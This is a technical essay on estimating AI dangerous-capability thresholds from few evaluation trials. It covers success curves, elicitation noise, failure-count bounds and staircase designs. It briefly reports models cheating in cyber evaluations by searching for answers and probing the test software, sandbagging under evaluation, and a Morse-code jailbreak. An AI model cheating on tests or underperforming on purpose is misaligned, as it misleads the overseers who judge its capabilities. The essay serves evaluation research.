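# Estimating Dangerous Capability Thresholds from Few Trials under Elicitation Noise

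## What is being estimated, and why trials are few

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether AI systems can do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run them, often before a new system's release, and the results influence what safeguards the developer puts in place. In a typical evaluation, the tester gives the system a task, some tools and a computing budget, then scores the outcome as a pass or a fail. One run of one system on one task is a trial. Trials on hard tasks are expensive, so testers often have to judge from a handful of them how hard a task the system can manage.

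Researchers faced this statistical problem long before AI. Those who study hearing and vision use a series of yes-or-no answers to estimate the faintest tone or dimmest light a person can detect, and toxicologists have estimated lethal doses in much the same way. Both fields developed sequential designs, in which the experimenter picks each next level based on the results so far, and these are a natural starting point when trials are few. AI systems add a difficulty because a trial may fail due to a broken tool, a clumsy prompt or a refusal, and such a failure is weak evidence about ability. Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out what a system can do: the prompts, the tools, the computing budget, any fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act over many steps).

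### Two meanings of "threshold"

A measured threshold is the task difficulty at which a system's success rate falls to a stated value, commonly 50% or 80%. It depends on the system and its setup, and more data make the estimate more precise. When difficulty is measured as the time a skilled human needs for the task, the threshold is usually called a "time horizon". A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. People choose that level according to how much harm they will tolerate, so trials can't determine it.

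Danger thresholds are mostly stated in words. In their survey of frameworks for the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's "High" tier covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and that such frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. An evaluation compares a measured threshold with a danger threshold, so someone has to translate the words into tasks and a success rate. A forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends describing the capability in general terms and then setting an evaluation score to represent it. If that is too hard, a developer can set a lower score that triggers a reassessment of the risks.

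Suppose a developer decides that a system needs stronger safeguards once it completes four-hour network intrusions half the time. A system measured to complete two-hour intrusions half the time is one doubling short of that level. The comparison fails if the two-hour figure is wrong or if the test tasks represent real ones poorly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It would probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real attacks are not drawn from that set, and its performance on them may be much higher.

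Developers often need to know whether the measured threshold could lie above the danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models had crossed the danger threshold. The upper end of the uncertainty range therefore matters most, and a few trials constrain it very loosely.

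### The success curve

The success curve gives the probability that a system passes a task at each level of difficulty. A convenient scale runs from tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes to tasks that take 16 hours, in doublings, which makes seven levels. Let $x$ be the number of doublings above 15 minutes. The usual S-shaped curve, turned round so that it falls as tasks get harder, is

$$p(x) = \gamma + \frac{1 - \gamma - \lambda}{1 + e^{k(x - m)}}$$

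The midpoint $m$ sets the curve's position on the scale, and the slope $k$ sets how quickly success declines. The decline spans many doublings when $k$ is small and happens within a single doubling when $k$ is large. The curve flattens at a ceiling of $1 - \lambda$ on very easy tasks and at a floor of $\gamma$ on very hard ones.

Experimental psychologists call this the psychometric function, and they call its two ends the lapse rate ($\lambda$) and the guess rate ($\gamma$). A person may miss a clearly audible tone because of a memory slip or a sneeze, two examples from *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020). A person who hears nothing will still pick the right answer out of $n$ about one time in $n$. For an AI system, a lapse is a failed trial on a task it could have done.

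Guessing gives a floor of 25% on four-option questions and almost nothing on open-ended tasks, where the floor comes from leaked answers and cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. AISI staff review transcripts manually to keep successful cheats out of the published scores, and as far as AISI knows, none has been counted.

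The ceiling and the floor both affect the measured threshold. The two success curves in the table have the same midpoint of two hours and the same slope of $k = 1$ per doubling.

| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lapses, floor at zero | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| 10% lapses, 2% floor | 86% | 80% | 66% | 46% | 26% | 12% | 6% |

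In the upper row, the 50% threshold is two hours and the 80% threshold is about 46 minutes. In the lower row, they are about 1 hour 46 minutes and 29 minutes. A modest lapse rate thus lowers the 50% threshold only slightly but lowers the 80% threshold by more than a third. If the lapse rate exceeds 20%, the curve never reaches 80%, so there is no 80% threshold, however capable the system is.

A handful of trials cannot pin down four parameters, partly because different parameters require trials at different difficulties. *ALINE* (2025) describes a machine-learning method that learns which measurement to take next. The method concentrated trials near the estimated threshold when its target was the threshold and slope, but used extreme, easy stimuli when its target was the guess and lapse rates. Mistakes on easy stimuli are more likely to be random than a sign of missing ability. On the scale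 above, learning the lapse rate means running trials on 15-minute tasks, even if the tester is worried about eight-hour ones. Without these trials, the tester cannot tell a ceiling of 100% from a ceiling of 80%.

A subject's lapse rate can also change with conditions. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) estimates that larger incentives cut the error rate at the lower end of the curve from about 21% to 1% without moving the threshold. Testers of AI systems cannot count on better elicitation leaving the threshold unchanged, because some elicitation faults reduce performance on hard tasks much more than on easy ones.

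### Elicitation noise

Elicitation noise is variation in results from the run or the setup rather than from the system's capability. It includes run-to-run randomness, differences between setups, and a one-sided error that lowers scores.

Run-to-run randomness is the most familiar of these. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same system in the same setup can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. At a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points over five independent trials and 11 over twenty. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, but more slowly when the tester keeps repeating one task, because repeated trials on the same task tend to give similar results (within-task correlation).

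Differences between setups do not shrink with repetition. Two testers using different prompts, tools or budgets can each get consistent results and still disagree, and running more trials with the same setups will not reveal the disagreement. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out the setup is a claim about a testing configuration. Many published claims do leave it out. In the paper's audit of academic evaluations, only about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. This matters because AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

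Test setups mostly understate a system's true ability, so averaging over several of them does not remove the error. A broken tool, an exhausted budget, a refusal or a misleading instruction turns a pass into a fail, and comparatively few faults do the reverse. If a system would pass with probability $p$ under good elicitation, and faults make a fraction $\lambda$ of its trials fail regardless, the pass rate approaches $(1-\lambda)p$ as trials accumulate. With $p$ at 50% and $\lambda$ at 30%, it approaches 35%. Running a hundred trials instead of ten narrows the interval around 35% but does not move it closer to 50%.

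Small faults also compound. In an example from Gringras and Salahshoor, nine aspects of a setup each preserve 95% of what the system could do, and together they preserve 63%. If each preserves 90%, together they preserve 39%. They assume the nine aspects are independent, which they note is a simplification because one aspect can make up for another.

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, fragments of text a few letters long, that an agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a human would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. If a system's true midpoint is eight hours but its budget runs out on any task longer than two, its success curve will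 drop between two and four hours, and a tester could not tell why from the passes and failures alone. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound while it is still rising with the budget.

Generous budgets and fine-tuning do not remove the problem either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns of "boring failures" of fine-tuning, in which a model may do better by using inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or the training may need more examples than the tester has. Sometimes nobody thinks of the right prompt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that was found, only after its release, to give bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. It concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

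The standard remedy is to examine each failure. METR (2024), an independent evaluation organisation, tells testers to use the best-performing version of the system and its scaffolding, then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also warns that testers who dismiss real failures as spurious will overestimate the system's capabilities.

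Picking the best-scoring setup also biases the estimate upward. If four setups each have a true success rate of 20% and each gets five trials, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one will show three or more passes. A tester who reports that setup's result will claim a success rate of 60% or higher. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the setup on one batch of trials and measuring it on a fresh batch, but this takes more trials.

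All of this assumes that the system is trying to succeed. Bengio and colleagues note that experimenters have observed "sandbagging", in which a model does worse under evaluation than elsewhere. For such a system, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural testing gives only a lower bound on capability, and that stronger elicitation does not change this. Statistical methods for few trials cannot solve this problem, so any upper bound computed from passes and failures holds only if the system is not holding back.

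### Why trials are few

Longer tasks use more tokens. AISI models the tokens needed for a success as a power of the time the task takes a human, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The longest tasks on the scale, at 16 hours, are 64 times as long as the shortest, at 15 minutes, so under this model one trial of the longest uses as many tokens as 18 to 64 trials of the shortest.

A single run can still cost little. For its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, while its partner, the security firm Irregular, capped each at 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 a run. The paper attributes the total expense to needing many tasks and several repeats of each. Even so, it describes its samples as too few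 to estimate true success rates precisely.

Good difficult tasks are harder to get than extra runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives examples from specialised benchmarks. Labelling 510 legal contracts for one benchmark cost an estimated $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians helped to build FrontierMath, which had around 300 problems in 23 categories, with fewer than three problems in some categories. Placing a task on a scale of human time takes further work, because a skilled person has to do the task or at least estimate how long it would take. Timing one person on one 16-hour task takes two working days.

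Someone then has to grade the results. A program can check whether an agent found a hidden string in a simulated network, but a laboratory protocol or a research plan needs an expert reader. Even with automatic scoring, staff still have to read transcripts for signs of cheating. AISI says that this extra work slows its results, and that fast deployment cycles may leave outside evaluators too little time to do it properly. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so by the time a slow, thorough evaluation is finished, the developer may have already replaced the model.

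### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a system fails all of $n$ independent trials at one level of difficulty, and let $p$ be its true success rate there. The chance of $n$ straight failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Medicine has used this formula for decades. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a disaster to use it, and noted that a small series provides very little evidence about safety. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the same warning about early drug trials. In an AI evaluation, the "adverse event" is a pass on a dangerous task. The right-hand column of the table assumes instead that every success rate from 0 to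 100% was equally likely before the first trial. It gives the value that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below after the trials.

| Failures, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Same, from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 45% | 39% |
| 8 | 31% | 28% |
| 10 | 26% | 24% |

These are weak statements. After five failures on four-hour tasks, a tester cannot rule out that the system passes 40% of such tasks. Bringing the upper bound below 10% takes 29 failures without a success, and bringing it below 5% takes 59. The popular shortcut of $3/n$, the "rule of three", is meant for more than 30 trials, and at three trials it gives an upper bound of 100%.

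The error bar that most evaluation reports print is misleading here. It is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, and at zero successes the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and suggests certainty. Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated data and found them too narrow even at 100 questions, where a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval like the one in the right-hand column. They think exact bounds, like those in the middle column, tend to be too wide.

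Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer that analysts put everything they already know into the prior. When there are no successes, supposedly neutral priors give conflicting results, and a deliberately cautious bound can make a later decision worse. AI testers usually know something relevant. A tester who has watched a system fail most two-hour tasks has no reason to think every success rate on four-hour tasks is equally likely. But people who disagree about the system will also disagree about the prior, which still strongly affects the estimate after three or five trials.

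Any interval the tester picks covers the success rate in the setup as run, including lapses in elicitation. For the developer whose danger threshold is a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks, five straight failures are just enough to put the system below that threshold with 95% confidence, if elicitation was perfect. With a lapse rate of 10%, the tester needs six. If faults spoil half of all trials, five failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 90%, and three failures don't rule out any success rate. These calculations also assume that trials are independent. If five attempts at one task always come out the same way, they provide only as much evidence as one attempt, and the upper bound on the success rate after one failure is 95%.

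## Mathematical results on staircase designs

A tester who runs every trial at one level of difficulty learns little if the system passes or fails them all. In a staircase design, the tester moves to a harder task after a success and an easier one after a failure, so the trials cluster at difficulties where the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood published the classic version in 1948 for testing explosives, where each trial applies a shock of known strength to a sample to see whether it goes off. Christensen and Novik (2026) note in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* that NATO standards and some United Nations test procedures still prescribe the method.

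Most of the theory is about doses, where the chance of a reaction rises with the dose. It also applies to AI evaluations if difficulty replaces dose and failure replaces reaction.

### The up-and-down rule

In the original rule, the tester runs one trial at a time on a scale of evenly spaced levels, moving up one level after a pass and down one level after a failure. On the scale from 15 minutes to 16 hours, one level is one doubling.

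The staircase settles around the 50% point because upward and downward moves have to balance. Take two neighbouring levels, $u$ and the harder $u+1$. The staircase cannot climb from $u$ to $u+1$ twice without coming back down in between, so over a long run it makes as many moves in one direction as in the other, give or take one. Let $\pi_u$ be the share of trials at level $u$ and $p_u$ the success rate there. Climbs come from passes at the lower level and descents from failures at the upper one, so

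$$\pi_u\,p_u = \pi_{u+1}\,(1-p_{u+1}), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\pi_{u+1}}{\pi_u} = \frac{p_u}{1-p_{u+1}}$$

The ratio is above 1 whenever the two success rates, $p_u$ and $p_{u+1}$, average more than 50%. Visits therefore become more frequent as difficulty rises to the 50% point and less frequent beyond it. Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, proves that the most visited level is the one whose success rate is closest to 50%. The table applies the formula to the success curve with a two-hour midpoint and no lapses.

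| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Long-run share of trials | 1% | 7% | 24% | 35% | 24% | 7% | 1% |

About 83% of the trials fall within one doubling of the threshold, compared with 43% if the tester had spread them evenly over the seven levels, but the tester learns little about the rest of the curve. For a curve shaped like the cumulative normal distribution, Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, shows that trials at the midpoint are best for locating it, while trials about 1.6 standard deviations to either side are best for estimating the slope.

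Now suppose the tester starts at 30 minutes and can afford eight trials.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 2 h | 4 h | 2 h | 1 h | 2 h |
| Result | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | |

A common estimate of the threshold is the average of the levels visited once the staircase is near it. Since each level is double the one below, the tester averages their logarithms. From the first failure onwards, the levels are 4, 2, 4, 2, 1 and 2 hours. The tester would have tried the last level next, and it is included because it depends on the result of trial 8. In base 2, the logarithms are 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1. Their mean is 7/6, so the estimate is $2^{7/6}$, or about 2.2 hours.

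The average leaves out the first three levels because they mostly reflect where the tester chose to start. Including them would lower the estimate to 1.7 hours. Averaging from the first failure reduces this bias but does not remove it. Oron shows that when the starting level is two or more levels from the target, the first reversal (a trial whose result differs from the one before) tends to fall on the same side of the target as the starting level. The second reversal is a worse place to begin averaging because it lies back towards the starting level, and he suggests the third as a possible place. In the example, the third reversal is trial 6, and averaging from there gives 2.0 hours.

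Many experimenters average only the levels at which reversals occur, which here gives 2.4 hours. Levitt recommends a version of this, citing sampling studies in which it did well. Oron argues against it mathematically, because using only the reversals over-represents levels far from the 50% point by a factor of up to two, which makes the average more variable than necessary. The 50% point can also be estimated from the pass rates. The system passed two of three trials at two hours and neither of two at four hours, and a straight line between those rates crosses 50% at about 2.4 hours. When a harder level has a higher pass rate than an easier one, isotonic regression pools the two before the line is drawn.

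The choice among these estimates matters less than the shortage of trials. Oron's rough benchmark for the variance is $p(1-p)/(nf^2)$, where $p$ is the target rate, $n$ the number of trials and $f$ the steepness of the curve at the target. The example curve drops by 25 percentage points per doubling at its midpoint, so the standard error there is $2/\sqrt{n}$ doublings, or 0.7 of a doubling for eight trials. The range one standard error either side of 2.2 hours is about 1.4 to 3.7 hours. Oron warns that failed experiments are "far from unlikely" at such sample sizes and that many statisticians express too much confidence in their favourite design.

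Averages are also biased near the ends of the scale. If a system's true threshold is 16 hours and the tester has no harder tasks, the staircase can move below 16 hours but not above it. On a curve with the same slope as before, the long-run average would be about 10.4 hours. One fix, which Oron takes from research on the senses, is to record levels as if the scale continued. After a pass at 16 hours, the tester records the next level as 32 hours but runs another 16-hour task. This works only if the system fails more than half of the hardest tasks. Otherwise, the recorded level won't reliably come back down, and the tester needs harder tasks.

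### Rules for other success rates

A tester may want the 80% threshold instead of the 50% one, for example because the developer worries less about a system that completes an attack half the time than about one that nearly always does. The most common way to target a higher success rate is to move up only after $k$ successes in a row at the same level, while still moving down after any failure. The count resets to zero after every move.

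If the success rate at a level is $p$, a stay there ends in a climb with probability $p^k$ and in a descent with probability $1-p^k$. The two are equal when

$$p^k = \tfrac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 2^{-1/k}$$

This gives 70.7% for $k=2$, 79.4% for $k=3$ and 84.1% for $k=4$. On the example curve, the 79.4% point is at about 47 minutes. Levitt's paper made these rules standard in hearing research. Harder trials in that field use quieter tones, so the level in his tables goes down after a run of correct answers.

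The biased coin reaches any target above 50%, including those between the values that whole numbers of successes allow. The tester moves down after every failure. After a success, the tester moves up with probability $b$ and otherwise runs another trial at the same level. Climbs and descents are equally likely when $bp = 1-p$, so

$$b = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For an 80% target, $b = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so the tester could toss two coins after each success and move up only if both land heads.

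When the two rules share a target, counting successes is the better choice. Oron proves that the counting rule's trials cluster more tightly around the target. In his calculations, the influence of the starting level takes about 20 to 40% more trials to fade under the biased coin. The coin's added randomness is a particular problem when trials are few. With $b=0.25$, a system that passes its first ten trials has a 6% chance of still being at the first level.

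Both rules are biased towards easy tasks. The system usually passes at an easy level, so the staircase stays there until enough successes accumulate, whereas the first failure ends a stay at a hard level. On the example curve, the long-run average for three in a row is 42 minutes when the true 79.4% threshold is 47. For the biased coin, it is 40 minutes when the true 80% threshold is 46. The original rule does not have this bias on a symmetric curve. For three in a row, the tester can remove most of the bias by averaging one entry per stay at a level instead of one per trial, which raises the result to about 47 minutes. This works because, as Oron proves, those entries have the same long-run distribution as those of a rule that runs a full group of three trials at each step, and that rule's average is much less biased.

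Lapses harm these rules more than the original one. With a lapse rate above about 21%, the success curve stays below 79.4%, so the three-in-a-row rule has no difficulty level at which to settle and drifts towards the easiest tasks. A tester who sees this drift should suspect the setup before drawing conclusions about the system.

### Several trials per step

AI testers can often run several trials at once, which makes it natural to look at a group of results before moving. With three trials per step, one rule is to move up if all three pass, stay if two pass, and move down if one or none does. The chance of three passes is $p^3$. The chance of one or none is $3p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)^3$, which simplifies to $(1-p)^2(1+2p)$. Setting the two equal gives

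$$p^3 - 3p^2 + 1 = 0$$

and the solution between 0 and 1 is $p \approx 0.653$. A tester who expected this rule to find the 50% point would be tracking the 65% point instead. On the example curve, that is a threshold of about 77 minutes rather than two hours.

Small changes to the rule shift the target. If the tester moves down after two passes instead of staying, the balance becomes $p^3 = 1/2$ and the target is 79.4%, the same target as the three-in-a-row rule. If two passes are enough to move up, the target is 50%.

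| Rule | Target | Target on the example curve | Average trials per move, near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up after a pass, down after a failure | 50% | 2 h | 1 |
| Up after two passes in a row | 70.7% | 65 min | 1.7 |
| Up after three passes in a row | 79.4% | 47 min | 2.4 |
| Biased coin, $b=0.25$ | 80% | 46 min | 2.5 |
| Groups of three: up on 3, stay on 2, down on 0 or 1 | 65.3% | 77 min | 5.4 |
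| Groups of three: up on 2 or 3, down on 0 or 1 | 50% | 2 h | 3 |

The group rule with a 65% target moves slowly because about 44% of steps near the target leave the tester at the same level. Running a group's trials side by side saves calendar time, but groups use more trials for each move. A group of three runs all its trials even when the first result has already determined the next move. The three-in-a-row rule stops at the first failure, so Oron can prove that it reaches its long-run pattern in fewer trials than the group rule with the same 79.4% target.

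When elicitation is unreliable, the majority rule in the last row makes the staircase less likely to turn back early. If lapses limit the success rate on easy tasks to 80%, a majority of three still passes about 90% of the time. Levitt describes a study of speech intelligibility that used a closely related rule because listeners' scores levelled off at 80%. The majority rule does not correct the threshold, though, because it still settles where half of the trials fail, whether from inability or from faults.

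Early cancer drug trials use a relative of the 65% rule called 3+3. Doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a serious reaction, they raise the dose for the next three. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose, and if two or more do, they go no higher. Oron models 3+3 as a group rule with three patients per step, followed by a switch to groups of six before the trial stops. The three-patient rule balances at the dose where 34.7% of patients have a serious reaction, the complement of a 65.3% success rate.

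This is slightly above the 20 to 33% range that Oron says such trials usually aim for. A worse fault is how long the starting dose keeps influencing later doses. Oron calculated how many trials the average level needs to cover 99% of the distance from the lowest dose to its long-run value. With ten doses, the group rule needed 27 to 81 trials, depending on the shape of the curve, while the two-in-a-row rule needed 17 to 39. Early drug trials typically have fewer than 40 patients, so many of them end before the doses settle near the long-run target. Oron says that most statisticians, himself included, regard the conservative protocols in common use as outdated.

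Medical trials raise doses cautiously because too high a dose can injure someone. In an AI evaluation that runs safely inside a simulated network, a hard task costs money but hurts nobody, so the tester has less reason to start with easy tasks and increase the difficulty slowly. The larger danger is stopping too soon. On the example curve, three trials on one-hour tasks produce one pass or none 18% of the time. A tester who stopped after that result would put the system's 50% threshold below one hour, when it is actually two hours.

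Some explosives tests instead stop after a fixed number of identical results. The recommended United Nations test starts with a strong stimulus and weakens it after each explosion, until six trials in a row at one level produce none. The material's "limiting stimulus" is the weakest stimulus that caused an explosion. Christensen and Novik argue that this number is not a property of the material, because it depends on the number of trials required and the spacing of the levels. Tests in the UN manual require 3, 6 or 25 trials without an explosion, depending on the test. In simulations of a single material, a friction test classified it as sensitive 77% of the time under one permissible reading of the manual's instructions and 88% of the time under another.

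An AI tester would make the same mistake by raising the difficulty after each pass, stopping after a fixed number of straight failures, and reporting the hardest level the system had passed. For the system with a two-hour midpoint, this procedure reports eight hours or more 17% of the time if the tester stops after three failures, and 44% of the time if the tester stops after six. Allowing more failures changes the quantity measured as well as the precision. A 50% threshold doesn't have this problem. Christensen and Novik simulated the up-and-down rule with two step sizes, and the step size affected how quickly the results became reliable but not the target.

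### Shrinking steps

A staircase with fixed steps never settles on one level. With a two-hour threshold, it still presents one-hour and four-hour tasks after a thousand trials, and only the average of the levels becomes more precise. Smaller steps would keep it closer to the target, but it would take longer to get there from a distant starting level.

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, resolved this by making the steps shrink as the trials go on. Let $x_n$ be the difficulty of trial $n$, measured in doublings, let $y_n$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let $\alpha$ be the target success rate. With the sign turned round for success rates that fall with difficulty, their rule is

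$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\,(y_n - \alpha)$$

For an 80% target, a pass raises the difficulty by $0.2\,a_n$ and a failure lowers it by $0.8\,a_n$. At a level where the system passes 80% of trials, four small rises offset one large fall, so the expected movement is zero. The multipliers $a_n$ have to shrink at the right speed, and $a_n = c/n$ works for a constant $c$. Their sum $c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$ is infinite, so the level can travel any distance from a poor start. The sum of their squares is finite, so the random errors eventually shrink to zero.

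The proof follows the average squared distance from the true threshold $\theta$, written $D_n$. One application of the rule changes it to

$$D_{n+1} = D_n + a_n^2\,e_n - 2a_n\,d_n$$

Here $e_n$ is the average of $(y_n-\alpha)^2$, which is never more than 1. The term $d_n$ is the average of $(x_n-\theta)(\alpha - p(x_n))$ and measures the pull back towards the threshold. It is never negative, because the success rate is below $\alpha$ on tasks harder than $\theta$ and above it on easier ones. Randomness can add only a finite total to $D_n$, since the $a_n^2$ have a finite sum. Because $D_n$ cannot fall below zero, the total pull must also be finite. If the level stayed away from $\theta$, the pull would add up to infinity, so $D_n$ must shrink to zero. Robbins and Monro assume that the curve is monotonic and not flat at the target, but they don't assume a formula for it. The proof also covers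 groups of trials, with the group's pass rate in place of $y_n$.

*On a Stochastic Approximation Method* (Chung, 1954) shows how to choose the steps and proves that, under a further assumption, the suitably scaled error approaches a normal distribution. According to Levitt, the best step on trial $n$ for a 50% target is $0.5/(bn)$, where $b$ is the steepness of the curve at the target. With the example curve's steepness of 0.25 per doubling, the first four steps are 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 doublings. A system that starts at 30 minutes, passes twice and then fails twice is next tested at 2 hours, 4 hours, 2.5 hours and 1.8 hours.

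The tester doesn't know the steepness beforehand, so they can choose the wrong step size. Levitt reports that steps twice the best size reduce efficiency by 25%, while steps half the best size reduce it by close to 100%. He advises testers to choose the larger size when in doubt. A staircase with shrinking steps would also take a long time to recover if a broken tool spoiled the first several trials. Between trials 9 and 16, the steps in the example add up to only 1.3 doublings, whereas the fixed staircase could move eight.

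The method also needs tasks of almost any difficulty. A tone can be made slightly louder or quieter, but an AI tester may have no task that takes 1.8 hours, and writing one is expensive. A compromise is to use a fixed staircase and halve its steps once or twice. Based on earlier sampling experiments, Levitt recommends halving the steps once, after the third run of moves in one direction, if the tester already roughly knows the curve's position and spread. Oron is less convinced because reducing the steps did not reliably improve results in his own simulations or another researcher's. For a short evaluation with ready-made tasks at each doubling, the fixed staircase is the safer choice. Bisection narrows the range faster still, but it treats every result as correct.

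### What the rules assume

All of these results assume that success becomes less likely as tasks get harder. Levitt lists four assumptions that experimenters usually make and considers only this one essential for the up-and-down rule, at least over the range of levels the experiment covers. If the success rate rises again at some harder level, the curve can cross 50% more than once, and the staircase may settle around the wrong crossing.

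The arguments for where the staircase settles also assume that trials are independent, meaning that the success rate at a level does not depend on earlier results. In the eight-trial example, the tester visits the two-hour level three times. If all three trials use the same task, and repeated runs of a task tend to agree, the results show whether the system can do that particular task. Choosing a new two-hour task at random each time keeps the trials close to independent and makes the success rate an average over two-hour tasks. The tester therefore needs several tasks at every level the staircase is likely to revisit, which is difficult when good hard tasks are scarce.

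People in hearing experiments can notice the pattern and anticipate the next tone, so experimenters often mix trials from two staircases at random. Levitt also proposes a check for whether answers depend on one another, which uses one staircase for the trial after each correct answer and the other for the trial after each mistake. If the two staircases end up at clearly different levels, the answers are dependent. An AI system that starts every trial with no memory of the last cannot anticipate the next one, but the check could still be useful for agents that keep notes or files between tasks.

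Finally, the system and its setup have to stay the same throughout the test. A staircase with fixed steps tracks gradual changes in the threshold fairly well, and Levitt lists this among its main uses. A staircase with shrinking steps tracks them badly, because the steps soon become too small to keep up. In AI evaluations the change is more likely to be sudden, for example when a tester repairs a broken tool halfway through. The results before and after the repair then come from different success curves, and their average estimates neither threshold. The tester should discard the earlier trials or rerun them.

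*Improved Sensitivity Testing of Explosives Using Transformed Up-Down Methods* points out that explosives testers commonly assume their step size is about one standard deviation of the response curve, and typically do not check this afterwards. The example curve has a standard deviation of about 1.8 doublings, so one-doubling steps are smaller than that. If a system's success rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% within half a doubling, it would pass almost every trial at one level and fail almost every trial at the next. The tester would then know which two levels the threshold lay between, but more trials at those levels would do little to narrow the range.

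## Mathematical results on bracketing and Bayesian designs

A staircase moves one level at a time, so a poor starting level wastes trials. It is faster to start with a bracket, a pair of levels between which the threshold probably lies. Each step tests a task in the middle of the bracket and keeps the harder half after a success or the easier half after a failure. On the scale from 15 minutes to 16 hours, the threshold can lie in eight places: below the easiest level, above the hardest, or in one of the six gaps between neighbours. If every result were correct, three halvings would identify the right place, and no design could guarantee doing so in fewer trials.

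### Plain bisection

Bisection's weakness is that the tester never returns to a discarded half. Take a system with a 50% threshold of about 5.7 hours and a slope of $k=1$ per doubling, as in the earlier example curve. It fails a two-hour task 18% of the time. If this happens on the first trial, the tester discards everything above two hours, and the search can end no higher than the gap between one and two hours. The system will probably pass every later task, so the search will end right next to the discarded half. A tester who sees this pattern should rerun the first trial, because the failure may have been a mistake.

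The usual protection is to run several trials at each step and follow the majority. Suppose the threshold can lie in 16 places, so that the search takes four steps, and let $q$ be the probability that a single trial misleads by failing on a task below the threshold or passing one above it. A majority of three misleads with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

This is 2.8% for $q=0.1$ and 21.6% for $q=0.3$. All four steps have to be right, so the chance of a correct search is $0.972^4$, or 89%, in the first case and $0.784^4$, or 38%, in the second.

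| Trials per step | Trials in all | Search correct if $q=0.1$ | Search correct if $q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 66% | 24% |
| 3 | 12 | 89% | 38% |
| 5 | 20 | 97% | 49% |
| 29 | 116 | over 99.9% | 95% |

An error rate of 0.3 is realistic because a search that is going well ends with tasks about 0.85 doublings from the threshold, where the example curve gives that rate. Extra trials reduce errors slowly at that distance, so using five trials per step instead of three raises the 38% only to 49%.

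Longer searches also need more trials at every step, because each step is another chance to go wrong. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, shows that a search of $s$ steps with $R$ trials each is correct with probability at least $1 - s\,e^{-R(1/2-q)^2}$. With three trials per step and $q=0.3$, this bound is negative for any search of more than one step, so it gives no guarantee. Keeping the bound fixed as searches get longer requires $R$ to grow with the logarithm of $s$. Nowak conjectures that any scheme based on repeating each query needs these extra trials.

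### Probabilistic bisection

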